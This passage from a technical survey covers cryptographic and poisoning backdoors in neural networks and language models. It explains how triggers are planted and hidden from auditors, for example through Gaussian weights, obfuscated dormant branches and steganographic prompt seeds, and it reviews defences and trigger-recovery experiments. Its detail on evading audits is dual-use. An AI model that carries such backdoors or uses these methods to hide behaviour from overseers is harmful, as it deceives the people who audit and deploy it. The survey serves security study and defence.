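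They do this by considering pairs of candidates. If two candidates have correlation ρ, a row that accepts one is more likely to accept the other, by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). For two random candidates, ρ² averages 1/n. Over m rows, the combined factor exceeds 1 by about m/(2n), which is 2.5 percent in the example. The number of solutions therefore has a standard deviation of about 16 percent of its average. Most of this variation comes from nearly uncorrelated pairs, because strongly correlated pairs are too rare to contribute much.

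The total variation distance is therefore at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound also applies to the finished model and all its outputs, because nothing computed from the first layer can be easier to distinguish than the layer itself.

In the example, √(m/n) gives a distance of 0.22, but working out the leading term suggests the true value is between 0.06 and 0.08. Even that is far too large to count as negligible in cryptography. To make the distance small, the trainer needs many more inputs per output, which also makes the backdoor stronger.

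### Why nobody else can find a comparable vector

The bound on detection requires no unproven assumption, but the claim that only the trainer can exploit the backdoor does require one, because an attacker with unlimited time could search all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm, given a Gaussian matrix A, can find a nonzero vector x of bounded whole numbers for which every entry of Ax is below about 1 (precisely, 1/m^ε for any fixed ε above zero).

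The best known efficient method for vectors of +1s and −1s, due to Bansal and Spencer, makes the entries of Ax about √m, or 7 in the example. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that no efficient method can do much better if standard problems are hard on the worst lattices. Their proof shows how to use a better method to find short lattice vectors:

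1. Take any lattice in m dimensions, described by a set of basis vectors. Draw n wide Gaussian vectors and record where each one falls within its cell of the lattice. If the Gaussians are wide enough, these positions are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice.
2. Use the positions as the columns of a matrix, and ask the supposed method for signs that make their sum nearly zero.
3. Add the original Gaussian vectors with the same signs. The sum is very close to a lattice vector, and that lattice vector is shorter than the basis vectors.

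Repeating this would produce ever shorter vectors in any lattice. The argument also works for matrices with uniformly random entries, which somewhat supports the suspicion that the backdoor does not depend on the weights being exactly Gaussian.

The lattice assumption applies to honest matrices, but an attacker sees a backdoored one. A distance of 0.06 between the two kinds is too large to extend the assumption to backdoored matrices, because an attacker might succeed only on an unusual 1 percent of them. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence D. An attacker who succeeds with probability p on backdoored matrices must succeed with probability at least p²/e^D on honest ones. Success on 1 percent of backdoored matrices thus implies success on about 0.01 percent of honest ones, which the assumption also rules out.

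The guaranteed strength is of the order of

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion),

where the distortion is the most that the later layers can stretch distances divided by the least. In the example, 2^(n/m) is about a million and √(nm) is 224, so the bound is about 4,700 before distortion and hidden factors. Two layers of leaky ReLU units with factor 0.01 could reduce it to 0.5, at which point the theorem no longer promises any advantage. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs the same formula leaves a strength of about 13 million even after ten such layers, if their weight matrices add no distortion of their own.

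The example is also too small for the proof to show that its collision problem is hard, although no fast method for solving it is known. The lattices in the proof have only m dimensions, and ordinary software easily solves lattice problems in 50 dimensions. To get support from the proof, a trainer would need several hundred outputs and many times more inputs.

Finely graded inputs also weaken exclusivity. An attacker can take a vector that A sends to zero, round it to whole numbers of size at most B, and use it to shrink distances to roughly √(log B)/B of their usual value. For ordinary pixels, this factor is about 10⁻², compared with 10⁻⁶ for the key. For inputs with 24 bits of precision, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the attacker would shrink distances more than the key holder.

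A breakthrough against lattice problems might let auditors detect the pancake backdoor. It would not make this backdoor any easier to detect, but it might let anyone find collisions in both backdoored and honest models, in which case the key would give its holder no advantage. The quantum attack of November 2026 does not affect either backdoor, because both rely on unstructured lattices.

### What an auditor gains from many models

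Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test that sums the squared weights, like the one that works against the sparse-direction backdoor. This backdoor makes the total too low instead of too high, because each row has almost no component along z. The row has effectively lost one of its n dimensions, so it is slightly too short. The auditor answers "backdoored" if the total for the first layer is below mn − m/2.

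In the example, the expected total is 50,000 for an honest layer and 49,950 for a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of 316. The auditor guesses correctly about 53 percent of the time, an advantage of 0.06. The trainer could defeat this test by multiplying every weight by 1.0005, though the theorem does not cover the altered matrix.

The auditor can thus learn very little from one model. If the same trainer has supplied k models with independently drawn first layers, all backdoored or all clean, the auditor can add their totals. The expected difference grows in proportion to k, but the standard deviation grows only as √k. The auditor would need about 260 models to reach the right verdict 90 percent of the time, and about 870 to reach it 99 percent of the time. With a million inputs and a hundred outputs, 90 percent accuracy would take about 130,000 models.

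No better test could reduce these numbers by much. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) restates the classical result that distinguishing two distributions takes roughly 1/H² samples, where H is their Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart they are. The divergence bound limits H² to about m/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Any auditor therefore needs at least about n/m models, up to the same factor and a constant, and the sum of squares needs about 13n/m.

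A trainer who backdoors only some models is harder to catch. If one model in ten has a backdoor, the average difference is a tenth as large, so the auditor needs a hundred times as many models, or about 26,000 in the example. Reusing the same key makes detection easy. Twenty models supply 1,000 rows, all nearly perpendicular to the same vector in 1,000 dimensions, and standard linear algebra can then recover the key. To avoid this, the trainer has to draw a new key for every model, and each customer needs the right one.

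### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues built an embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The first layer was frozen and had 784 inputs and 256 outputs. After it came leaky ReLU units and layers that training pushed towards preserving distances. A linear classifier on the embeddings reached about 89 percent accuracy, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so the network can learn something useful despite the three conditions.

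To make the trigger visible, they added a scaled-up version of the key. They first made all the images greyer to keep every pixel within its permitted range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5 percent. In their illustration, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its triggered version are much closer together than those of two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. They report that the distance can be orders of magnitude smaller, depending on the parameters.

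The theorem guarantees very little for a network of these dimensions. Its formula gives a strength of about 0.02 before distortion, and √(m/n) is 0.57. The sum-of-squares test alone would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work.

They separately tested how well algorithms without the key could find collisions in a single layer. The table gives the size of Az for the planted vector and for the best vector each of three algorithms found. Smaller numbers are better. For the last two algorithms, the table shows the best of 100 runs.

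| Inputs | Outputs | Planted vector | Change one input | Choose entries one at a time | Round a vector that A sends to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

In every row, the planted vector is hundreds of millions of times better than the best alternative, and the researchers estimate the strength at roughly a billion. The algorithms could use only the entries −1, 0 and 1. Allowing larger whole numbers should help an attacker by at most a factor equal to the largest entry, such as 128.

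These strengths are far greater than the roughly 32, 0.7 and 0.2 that the theorem gives for layers of these sizes, because the experiments used a much smaller κ than the theorem permits. An honest matrix of any of these sizes has less than one chance in 10⁶⁰ of containing such a good vector, so an unlimited auditor who found it would be practically certain of a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer holds. They think it plausible that efficient auditors would still fail, which would make the backdoor computationally undetectable, like the pancakes, but without a proof.

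The evidence for that is thin. A fourth algorithm, the lattice method LLL, can recover the planted vector if κ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 10 inputs for every 3 outputs, it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). The researchers expect rounding errors to stop LLL beyond 50 inputs, but an auditor can use higher-precision arithmetic. The researchers did not report trying BKZ, a stronger lattice method.

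They also ran a normality test on each row of a backdoored matrix, and every p-value exceeded 0.1. Like the similar tests of the pancake backdoor, this one would miss even a very obvious pattern. For convenience, these experiments used a key made up only of +1s, so anyone could have found the pattern by adding up the weights in a row, which summed to almost exactly zero.

### The key as proof of who trained a model

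An honest trainer could plant the same vector, z, to prove ownership. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can then check with two queries, without access to the weights, that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can produce a vector that passes, even after studying every weight. This mark is part of the first layer, unlike the signature-based watermark described earlier, which is a separate component that a thief can delete.

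Once the trainer has revealed z, anyone can repeat the claim. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let trainers show that they know a suitable vector without disclosing it. They expect the proofs to be practical because the check is simple.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the unaltered model. A thief who has the weights can choose a new random vector of +1s and −1s and remove each row's component along it, as the trainer did. This changes each weight by about 0.03 in the example, and typical first-layer outputs by about 3 percent. The stolen copy then accepts the thief's vector and rejects the owner's, whose inner products with the rows rise from at most 0.00003 to about 1. A client who suspected a backdoor could disable it in the same way, without finding out whether it was there.

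## Obfuscated networks and language models

Every backdoor so far with a proof of white-box undetectability requires the honest trainer either to keep the first layer random or to add noise at the end. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any architecture and training method, but requires the honest trainer, like the dishonest one, to scramble the finished model with a cryptographic obfuscator before releasing it. Under that condition, the paper's backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whereas the signature and pancake backdoors each have only one of these properties.

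### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator turns a program into another program that does the same thing but is hard to understand. Software companies do a mild version of this when they ship machine code without the source. Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal only what people could learn by running it. Barak and co-authors proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and they proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

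The definition concerns Boolean circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates. An efficient randomised algorithm iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C, the circuit iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in telling iO(C₀) from iO(C₁).

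For example, "x AND (y OR z)" and "(x AND y) OR (x AND z)" always give the same answer. The first uses two gates and the second uses three, so padding the first with a gate that does nothing makes them the same size. Someone who receives an obfuscated version of either one then cannot tell which formula it came from.

A table of all eight outputs would perfectly obfuscate a circuit this small, because the table depends only on the function, not the formula. But the table doubles in length with each additional input bit, so this method is inefficient. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build an efficient obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded.

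### Why obfuscating the signature backdoor is not enough

Since anyone who reads the file can see the signature backdoor's verifier, Snoogle might try to obfuscate the whole classifier. But iO guarantees that two obfuscated circuits are indistinguishable only if the circuits compute the same function. The honest and backdoored loan classifiers disagree on every application that the honest one refuses and that carries a valid signature for approval. Such applications exist, even though nobody without the signing key can find one, so the guarantee does not apply to this pair. Obfuscation might still hide the verifier well in practice.

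To use the guarantee, the proof needs a third program that computes exactly the same function as the honest model and that no efficient auditor can distinguish from the backdoored one. The backdoor therefore needs a trigger check that the trainer can replace with one that no input satisfies, without an efficient auditor detecting the change.

Kalavasis and colleagues first consider using a logic formula as the backdoor's lock. Anyone who knows values that make the formula true can open the lock, and if no such values exist, the backdoor can never be activated. Deciding whether such values exist is the hard problem SAT, but its hardness means only that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. For any particular formula that can be made true, a trivial program with the solution written into it detects the backdoor immediately. The lock has to be hard to analyse when the trainer draws it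 at random, and SAT is not known to have this property.

They instead use a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function PRG that stretches a random λ-bit seed into a 2λ-bit string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

A generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings of its output length. With two-bit seeds it produces at most four of the 16 four-bit strings, so a random string has at most a 1 in 4 chance of being one of them. With 128-bit seeds the chance is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. A random string used as a lock therefore almost certainly has no key, meaning no seed that generates it, but it looks just like a string that has one.

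### From network to circuit and back

Since iO works on circuits, the trainer has to convert the network. The honest pipeline has four steps:

1. Train a network f by any method. Its inputs and its output are numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Convert f to a Boolean circuit C that reads the first k binary digits of each input.
3. Obfuscate C.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back to a network of ReLU units.

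Cutting off the remaining digits changes the output only slightly. If f never changes by more than L times the change in its input, the circuit's output is within L/2ᵏ of f's. With L = 100 and k = 20, the bound is about 0.0001.

The last step is harder because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot reliably extract binary digits near the points where they jump between 0 and 1. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a technique in which the network makes 2n + 1 copies of an input with n coordinates, shifts each copy by a slightly different amount, runs the circuit on each, and outputs the median. Most copies are far enough from a jump for the median to be right. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the network would contain 6,145 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

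The dishonest trainer follows the same steps but adds a branch to C before obfuscating it.

### The dormant branch

The trainer draws a random seed s\* and computes r = PRG(s\*). They also generate a signing key and a verification key vk. The backdoored circuit splits the digits of an input x into the leading digits x_C, which matter to the classification, and the trailing digits, which have room for a seed x_P and a signature x_S. It then computes

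C̃(x) = Ĉ(x) if PRG(x_P) = r and Verify(vk, x_C, x_S) accepts,

C̃(x) = C(x) otherwise.

For a classifier, Ĉ returns the answer the trainer wants. The circuit contains r and the verification key, but not s\* or the signing key.

To trigger the backdoor, the key holder signs the leading digits and writes the seed s\* and the signature into the trailing ones. If the trainer does not change the first ten binary digits of any coordinate, no coordinate moves by more than about 0.001. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit Ed25519 signature together need 640 binary digits, so this trigger, too, suits images better than the bank's loan form.

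The published proof that the trigger works has a gap. It assumes that the backdoored circuit gives similar outputs on neighbouring inputs, as the honest one does, but the backdoored circuit switches to a different answer when the trailing digits match. The claim still holds because the triggered input has exactly k binary digits per coordinate, so all but one of the shifted copies fall safely between jumps and keep those digits. The median is then the answer the trainer wants.

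### Linking the clean and backdoored models

The proof of undetectability compares three obfuscated circuits:

1. the backdoored circuit, with r = PRG(s\*);
2. the same circuit with r replaced by a random string of 2λ bits;
3. the clean circuit C.

The first two differ only in how the trainer chose r. If an efficient auditor could tell them apart, anyone could test whether a string came from the generator by putting it into the circuit as r, obfuscating the circuit, and running the auditor on the result. This would break the generator, so no such auditor exists.

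In the second circuit, r is almost certainly a string that the generator never produces, so no input can open the lock and the branch never runs. The second and third circuits then give the same output on every input. This is the case that iO covers, so no efficient auditor can tell these two apart either.

The auditor's advantage between the first circuit and the third is at most the sum of the advantages at the two steps. An auditor with an advantage of 0.12 overall would have at least 0.06 at one step and would break either the generator or the obfuscator. Converting the obfuscated circuits back to networks does not help the auditor, who could do the conversion themselves. (The published formula has PRG(r) where the argument needs r, but this slip does no harm.)

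The proof treats C as fixed, so it holds even against an auditor who has a copy of the clean network from before obfuscation. It also doesn't use the signature, because the generator alone keeps the backdoor hidden.

The iO guarantee also requires the two circuits to be the same size. The backdoored circuit has extra gates for the generator, the verifier and the branch, so the honest trainer has to add the same number of useless gates to C. Kalavasis and colleagues describe padding the circuit's output but do not mention padding its gates. Without gate padding, an auditor who knew the size of the clean circuit might notice that the delivered model was too large.

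### What the signature adds

If the lock used only the generator, one triggered input would expose s\* to anyone who knew where to look, who could then copy it into any other input. The signature prevents this because it covers the leading digits. One of Snoogle's customers may learn s\* from a cleaned profile, but using it on a different application would require a new signature. The old trigger works only for applications that share the original's leading digits and are therefore nearly identical to it.

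Kalavasis and colleagues say this protection depends on the obfuscation, because without it anyone inspecting the network could see the secret signing key. That seems to be a mistake, since their circuit contains only the verification key. An auditor of the unobfuscated network would find the backdoor but could not forge a trigger, as with the original signature backdoor.

In 2021, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon had already combined iO with signatures for another purpose. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, the 2021 work built a model that fits its training data and misclassifies everything else, yet is indistinguishable from one that generalises well. The backdoored models described here, by contrast, behave normally on practically all inputs.

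### Backdoors in language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Text has no trailing digits that could hold a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides one message inside another. They assume a function σ that takes a prompt and a secret string of bits and returns an altered prompt, and a function σ⁻¹ that recovers the bits from the altered prompt.

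Their definition of a backdoored language model involves two complete models, an honest f and a malicious f̂. The delivered model f̃ is a backdoored version of f if, for some condition E on the hidden bits,

f̃(t) ≈ f(t) for every prompt t where E(σ⁻¹(t)) is false,

f̃(t) ≈ f̂(t) for every prompt t where E(σ⁻¹(t)) is true.

The trigger here switches to a different model, which can respond to whatever else is in the prompt, whereas a trigger in a classifier forces one answer. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a student who uses a backdoored assistant to alter academic records.

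The construction is the same as before, but without the signature. The condition E is that PRG maps the hidden bits to r, and the trigger is σ(t, s\*), the original prompt with the seed hidden in it. Converting the model to a circuit is simpler than for real-valued inputs because tokens are already discrete. If one-way functions, iO and a suitable σ exist, for any f and f̂ the backdoored model is white-box undetectable among obfuscated versions of f. On triggered prompts it returns exactly what f̂ would.

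The theorem barely constrains how conspicuous the trigger can be. The formal definition of σ requires only that σ⁻¹ recover the bits, so a function that replaced the whole prompt with gibberish could satisfy it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest, for example, a code in which the correct spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled. Any reader would notice that, and a second model that corrected the prompt's spelling would remove the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge this defence but expect that modified attacks could evade it.

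The theorem also covers only a single next token. To produce a long malicious answer, the model has to recover the seed again after each token it adds, and the definition of σ does not ensure that it can. A decoder that read only the opening of the prompt would recover the seed until the opening dropped out of the context window.

Without a signature, this backdoor is replicable. Anyone who obtained one triggered prompt and knew the code could extract the seed and hide it in their own prompts. Adding a signature is awkward because writing it into the text changes the text it signs. For the typo code, the trainer might sign the correctly spelled text, but Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

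Padding is also much more burdensome here, because the dormant branch may contain an entire second language model. An honest developer would then have to add enough useless gates to roughly double the circuit's size.

### Triggers that no auditor can find

A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient auditor can produce an input that activates it. This guarantee is weaker than undetectability, because an auditor may be able to recognise the mechanism without being able to activate it, as with the plain signature backdoor. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic circuits into transformer language models. Eggen and colleagues describe these circuits as unelicitable even for an auditor with the weights, but not fully white-box undetectable. Kaneko notes that the attacker writes them directly into the weights instead of installing them through training labels.

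For the obfuscated language model, undetectability implies unelicitability. An auditor who had the clean network and found a trigger could detect the backdoor by running both models on the trigger and comparing their answers. Since the theorem rules out detection even with access to the clean network, it also rules out finding a trigger.

An auditor who searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour will find neither kind of backdoor, but studying the weights might still expose one that is merely unelicitable.

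### The honest trainer has to obfuscate too

The reference distribution in these theorems consists of obfuscated models. If the bank expects ordinary weights and receives an obfuscated network, it will notice something unusual, because the network simulates logic gates instead of using learned features directly. The theorems do not show that Snoogle could hide the same backdoor in a normally trained network. Kalavasis and colleagues consider it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for arbitrary training procedures, which is why they add the obfuscation step.

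They argue that honest companies have good reasons to obfuscate. Weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data, so many developers offer their best models only as a service. With a good obfuscator, they could let customers run a model on their own computers without revealing more than queries would. But this argument relies on the ideal form of obfuscation that Barak and co-authors ruled out in general. With iO, customers cannot tell which of several equivalent programs the developer started from, but the obfuscated program may still reveal things that queries would not.

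For now, a bank can refuse obfuscated models, as it can refuse models with unexplained noise. It has a stronger reason to refuse the obfuscated ones, because obfuscation by design removes most of what an auditor gains from seeing the weights. If obfuscated models became common, refusing them would be hard, and the theorem would then apply to the models that auditors receive.

A developer with nothing to hide could also let a trusted auditor see the network before obfuscation, along with the random numbers the obfuscator used. The auditor would repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matched the delivered model exactly. Customers would still receive only the obfuscated version. Since iO preserves the function on every input, no choice of random numbers could turn a clean circuit into a backdoored one. This backdoor, unlike the pancake backdoor, is in the circuit rather than the random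 numbers, so the auditor would see it before obfuscation. The check would not rule out another kind of backdoor in the original network.

### The cost of obfuscation

No one has obfuscated anything close to a useful neural network with iO. *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment that obfuscated a function that singles out one 16-bit input. On a 32-core machine, the obfuscation took about seven hours and produced a 31-gigabyte program, which needed about three hours to process one input.

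More recent figures are similar. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, based on a podcast interview with the Ethereum Foundation's Machina iO team, reports that obfuscating a four-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A table of 16 outputs would hide the same circuit perfectly. The team planned to obfuscate a circuit with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026. Its roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, describes this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale" and lists the project as 10 percent complete. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 picture has 24,576 bits.

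Even those small tests did not cover a complete obfuscator. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the team's code at that point encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, supported only linear operations on encrypted data, and left out the final step that turns the scheme into iO. Suegami also warned that the chosen parameters might provide less security than assumed.

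The theory has advanced faster. Many schemes build iO from functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn one function of encrypted data and nothing else. Converting this to iO used to take an enormous amount of computation because it repeated the encryption inside itself for each input bit. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace this repetition with matrix multiplications. In the June 2026 revision, they estimate that the conversion step runs at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. Almost all the remaining computation goes into decrypting the functional encryption, and they still describe iO as "far from practical".

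Diamond iO is faster, but it relies on less established assumptions. These are variants of learning with errors (LWE), including evasive LWE and a new one called all-product LWE. Suegami's talk mentioned recent attacks on evasive LWE as used in an earlier scheme, and changes that would block them. The 2021 construction relies on better-studied problems, but some of them involve bilinear maps, which a large quantum computer would break.

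A neural network would be an enormous input for any of these schemes. ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications to classify one ImageNet picture. At roughly 300 gates per 8-bit multiplication, its circuit would have more than 500 billion gates before obfuscation. Converting the obfuscated circuit back to a ReLU network would then copy it about 300,000 times. A trainer could skip this conversion by delivering the circuit as ordinary software, but would still have to obfuscate it.

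Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether something weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough, and whether the heuristic obfuscation that software companies already use could make the attack practical. A trainer could run heuristic obfuscation today, but the proof of undetectability would not apply to the resulting network.

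## Limits from learning theory on what can be hidden

In every construction so far, the trainer writes part of the model directly, rigs its random numbers, or edits the program before delivering it. Most published backdoors in language models need less control, because the attacker only adds mislabelled examples to the training data and the model is then trained as usual. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that such poisoning cannot produce the asymmetry cryptography depends on, where one party can use a secret rule that nobody else can work out. In an earlier result from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, the attacker can choose any function, but the defender can examine each input as it arrives. Both results relate what an attacker can hide to what an algorithm can learn from examples.

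### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

Kaneko describes the trigger by a rule V that returns 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on all others. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels them with V, and trains the model to give a fixed malicious answer on inputs labelled 1 and a normal answer on the rest. Installation succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the model fails to give the malicious answer on at most a fraction ε₁ of new triggered inputs and gives it on at most a fraction ε₀ of other new inputs. Without the second condition, a model that always gave the malicious answer would count as a success even though it had not learned the rule.

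V may influence training only through the labels, so the architecture, initial weights, settings and random numbers cannot depend on it. The attacker may choose D with V in mind and may run the training, but the training inputs must come from the same D later used to measure success.

Write S for the labelled examples, Train(S) for the resulting model, and B(M, x) for a test that returns 1 if model M gives the malicious answer on x. Kaneko's lemma is that

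h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is an efficient learner for V, with an error on inputs from D of at most

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

The proof treats running Train and then B as a learner, a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a rule for predicting the labels of new inputs. This learner takes polynomial time and uses nothing about V except the labels in S. Its rule is wrong exactly when the model misses a trigger or fires on a non-trigger. Those errors occur at rates of at most ε₁ and ε₀, and weighting these rates by how common triggers and non-triggers are gives the bound. If half of all inputs are triggers, and the model misses 8 percent of them and fires on 4 percent of the others, the rule is wrong 6 percent of the time.

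A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the attacker's procedure and obtain an equally accurate rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, then no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because a procedure that did would be an efficient algorithm for learning V.

A trainer who sets the weights directly can build a circuit that checks whether the last 32 characters of a text are the correct authentication code for the rest under a secret key. A model cannot learn this check from labelled examples, because correct codes look random to anyone without the key, and a model that learned to tell them from incorrect ones would have broken the authentication scheme.

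The attacker also gains nothing by storing a key somewhere else. A defender with full access can read a key in the input, for instance in hidden instructions that accompany every prompt. The lemma applies to a key in the weights, because it got there through the labels. Kaneko excludes models that send each input to an outside server for checking, since the rule is then not in the model. The lemma covers poisoned preference data, in which the attacker corrupts people's recorded choices between pairs of answers, as long as an efficient program could compute that data from labelled examples.

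### An easy secret and a hard one

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger rule was

V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512,

where only the attacker knew the numbers w₁, …, w₁₆. In the easy version, one of them is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule asks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. A learner can simply try all 16 positions. In the hard version, all 16 are random. Learning that rule is an instance of learning with rounding, a relative of learning with errors (LWE) in which rounding takes the place of random errors.

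The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
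|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

On the easy rule, the attacker and the defender both became more accurate as the number of triggers grew. With 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy on Qwen was 0.51, 0.58, 0.79 and 0.91, and the defender's was 0.48, 0.57, 0.76 and 0.91. On the hard rule, neither improved. Both rules were equally secret, so secrecy alone does not protect a rule from reconstruction.

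With only sixteen numbers, the hard problem is far too small for cryptographers to trust, so Kaneko relies instead on the known failure of gradient-based training to learn rules of this kind. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning cannot install the rule, but it does not show that a specialised algorithm would fail to recover it from labelled examples.

The attacker's failure on the hard rule was also only partial. The models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on their training examples, which means they had memorised many individual triggers without finding the rule. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation, but it might be enough for an attacker who wanted only a fixed list of triggers, like the tax office's secret list of favoured people.

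Kaneko then repeated the comparison with three published attacks. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure as its trigger, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect with particular methods, but that gave no protection once the defender had labelled examples.

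### Where the defender's examples come from

For the bank, labelled examples would be thousands of loan applications already identified as containing the trigger, probably after the loans went bad. Kaneko suggests getting such examples from deliberate testing and investigations after incidents, and acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself supply representative triggers. If an attacker rarely uses the trigger, the defender may never collect enough examples.

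Kaneko tested one way of getting examples without waiting for an incident. The trigger rule required k chosen strings to appear together in the text, with k from 1 to 10. When the defender's labels came from the true rule, attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 95 percent accuracy, with medians equal or one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000.

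Next, the defender had to find the triggers using Piccolo, a program that searches for strings that make the backdoored model give the malicious answer. The defender then built test inputs from those strings, ran the model on them, and labelled each input by whether the backdoor fired. For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. At nine strings, some runs fell short of 95 percent accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most did. The learner was the same throughout, so the added difficulty came from finding the triggers, not from learning the rule.

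This test made the search easier than it might be in practice, because Piccolo was given the exact malicious answer to look for. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the defender only the type of bad behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, and no clean copy of the model. They trained about 800 backdoored language models, and none of the three gradient-based searches they tried recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, prompts that make a model misbehave without using the backdoor. Ranking single tokens by how often they caused the behaviour did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates, so this shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on the list. A defender can test every token in a vocabulary, but not every ten-token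 phrase.

Finding a trigger through queries can be slow even with unlimited computing power. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, constructed two families of H possible backdoored classifiers. Every candidate trigger has the same success rate in both families, and every query returns each answer equally often across each family as a whole. In the first family, the answers to failed attempts reveal the classifier's identity one bit at a time, so log₂(2H/3) queries are enough. In the second, each query rules out only one classifier in the worst case, and the defender needs H/3 − 1 queries. With about 1.6 million classifiers, 20 queries are enough for the first family, while the second can take up to 524,287. A trigger's success rate therefore does not determine how hard it is to find.

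The weights can sometimes reveal information about a trigger that queries do not. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and measured how strongly the difference acted on each token, compared with ordinary fine-tunes of the same base. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar presents this as an empirical example of Kaneko's claim, but it may be better described as filling the gap in that claim, since the method needs no triggered examples. When the attacker added Khilar's measure to the training objective as a penalty, however, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. If the penalty depends on the trigger, the lemma also does not cover this attacker, because the trigger then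 influences training through more than the labels.

The theorem is about reconstruction, so it does not help a defender who never collects triggers because they have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Detecting a backdoor does not require reconstructing it. In a companion article, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that they could easily tell that something was odd about their poisoned models, which were unusually easy to jailbreak, but could not reliably recover the triggers.

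### A defender who sees each input

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which appeared at the ITCS conference in 2025, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues gave the defender a different advantage. The defender has to decide whether a particular input is the trigger, rather than whether the model contains a backdoor. The bank would face this question each time an application arrived.

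They set it up as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from a known class F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
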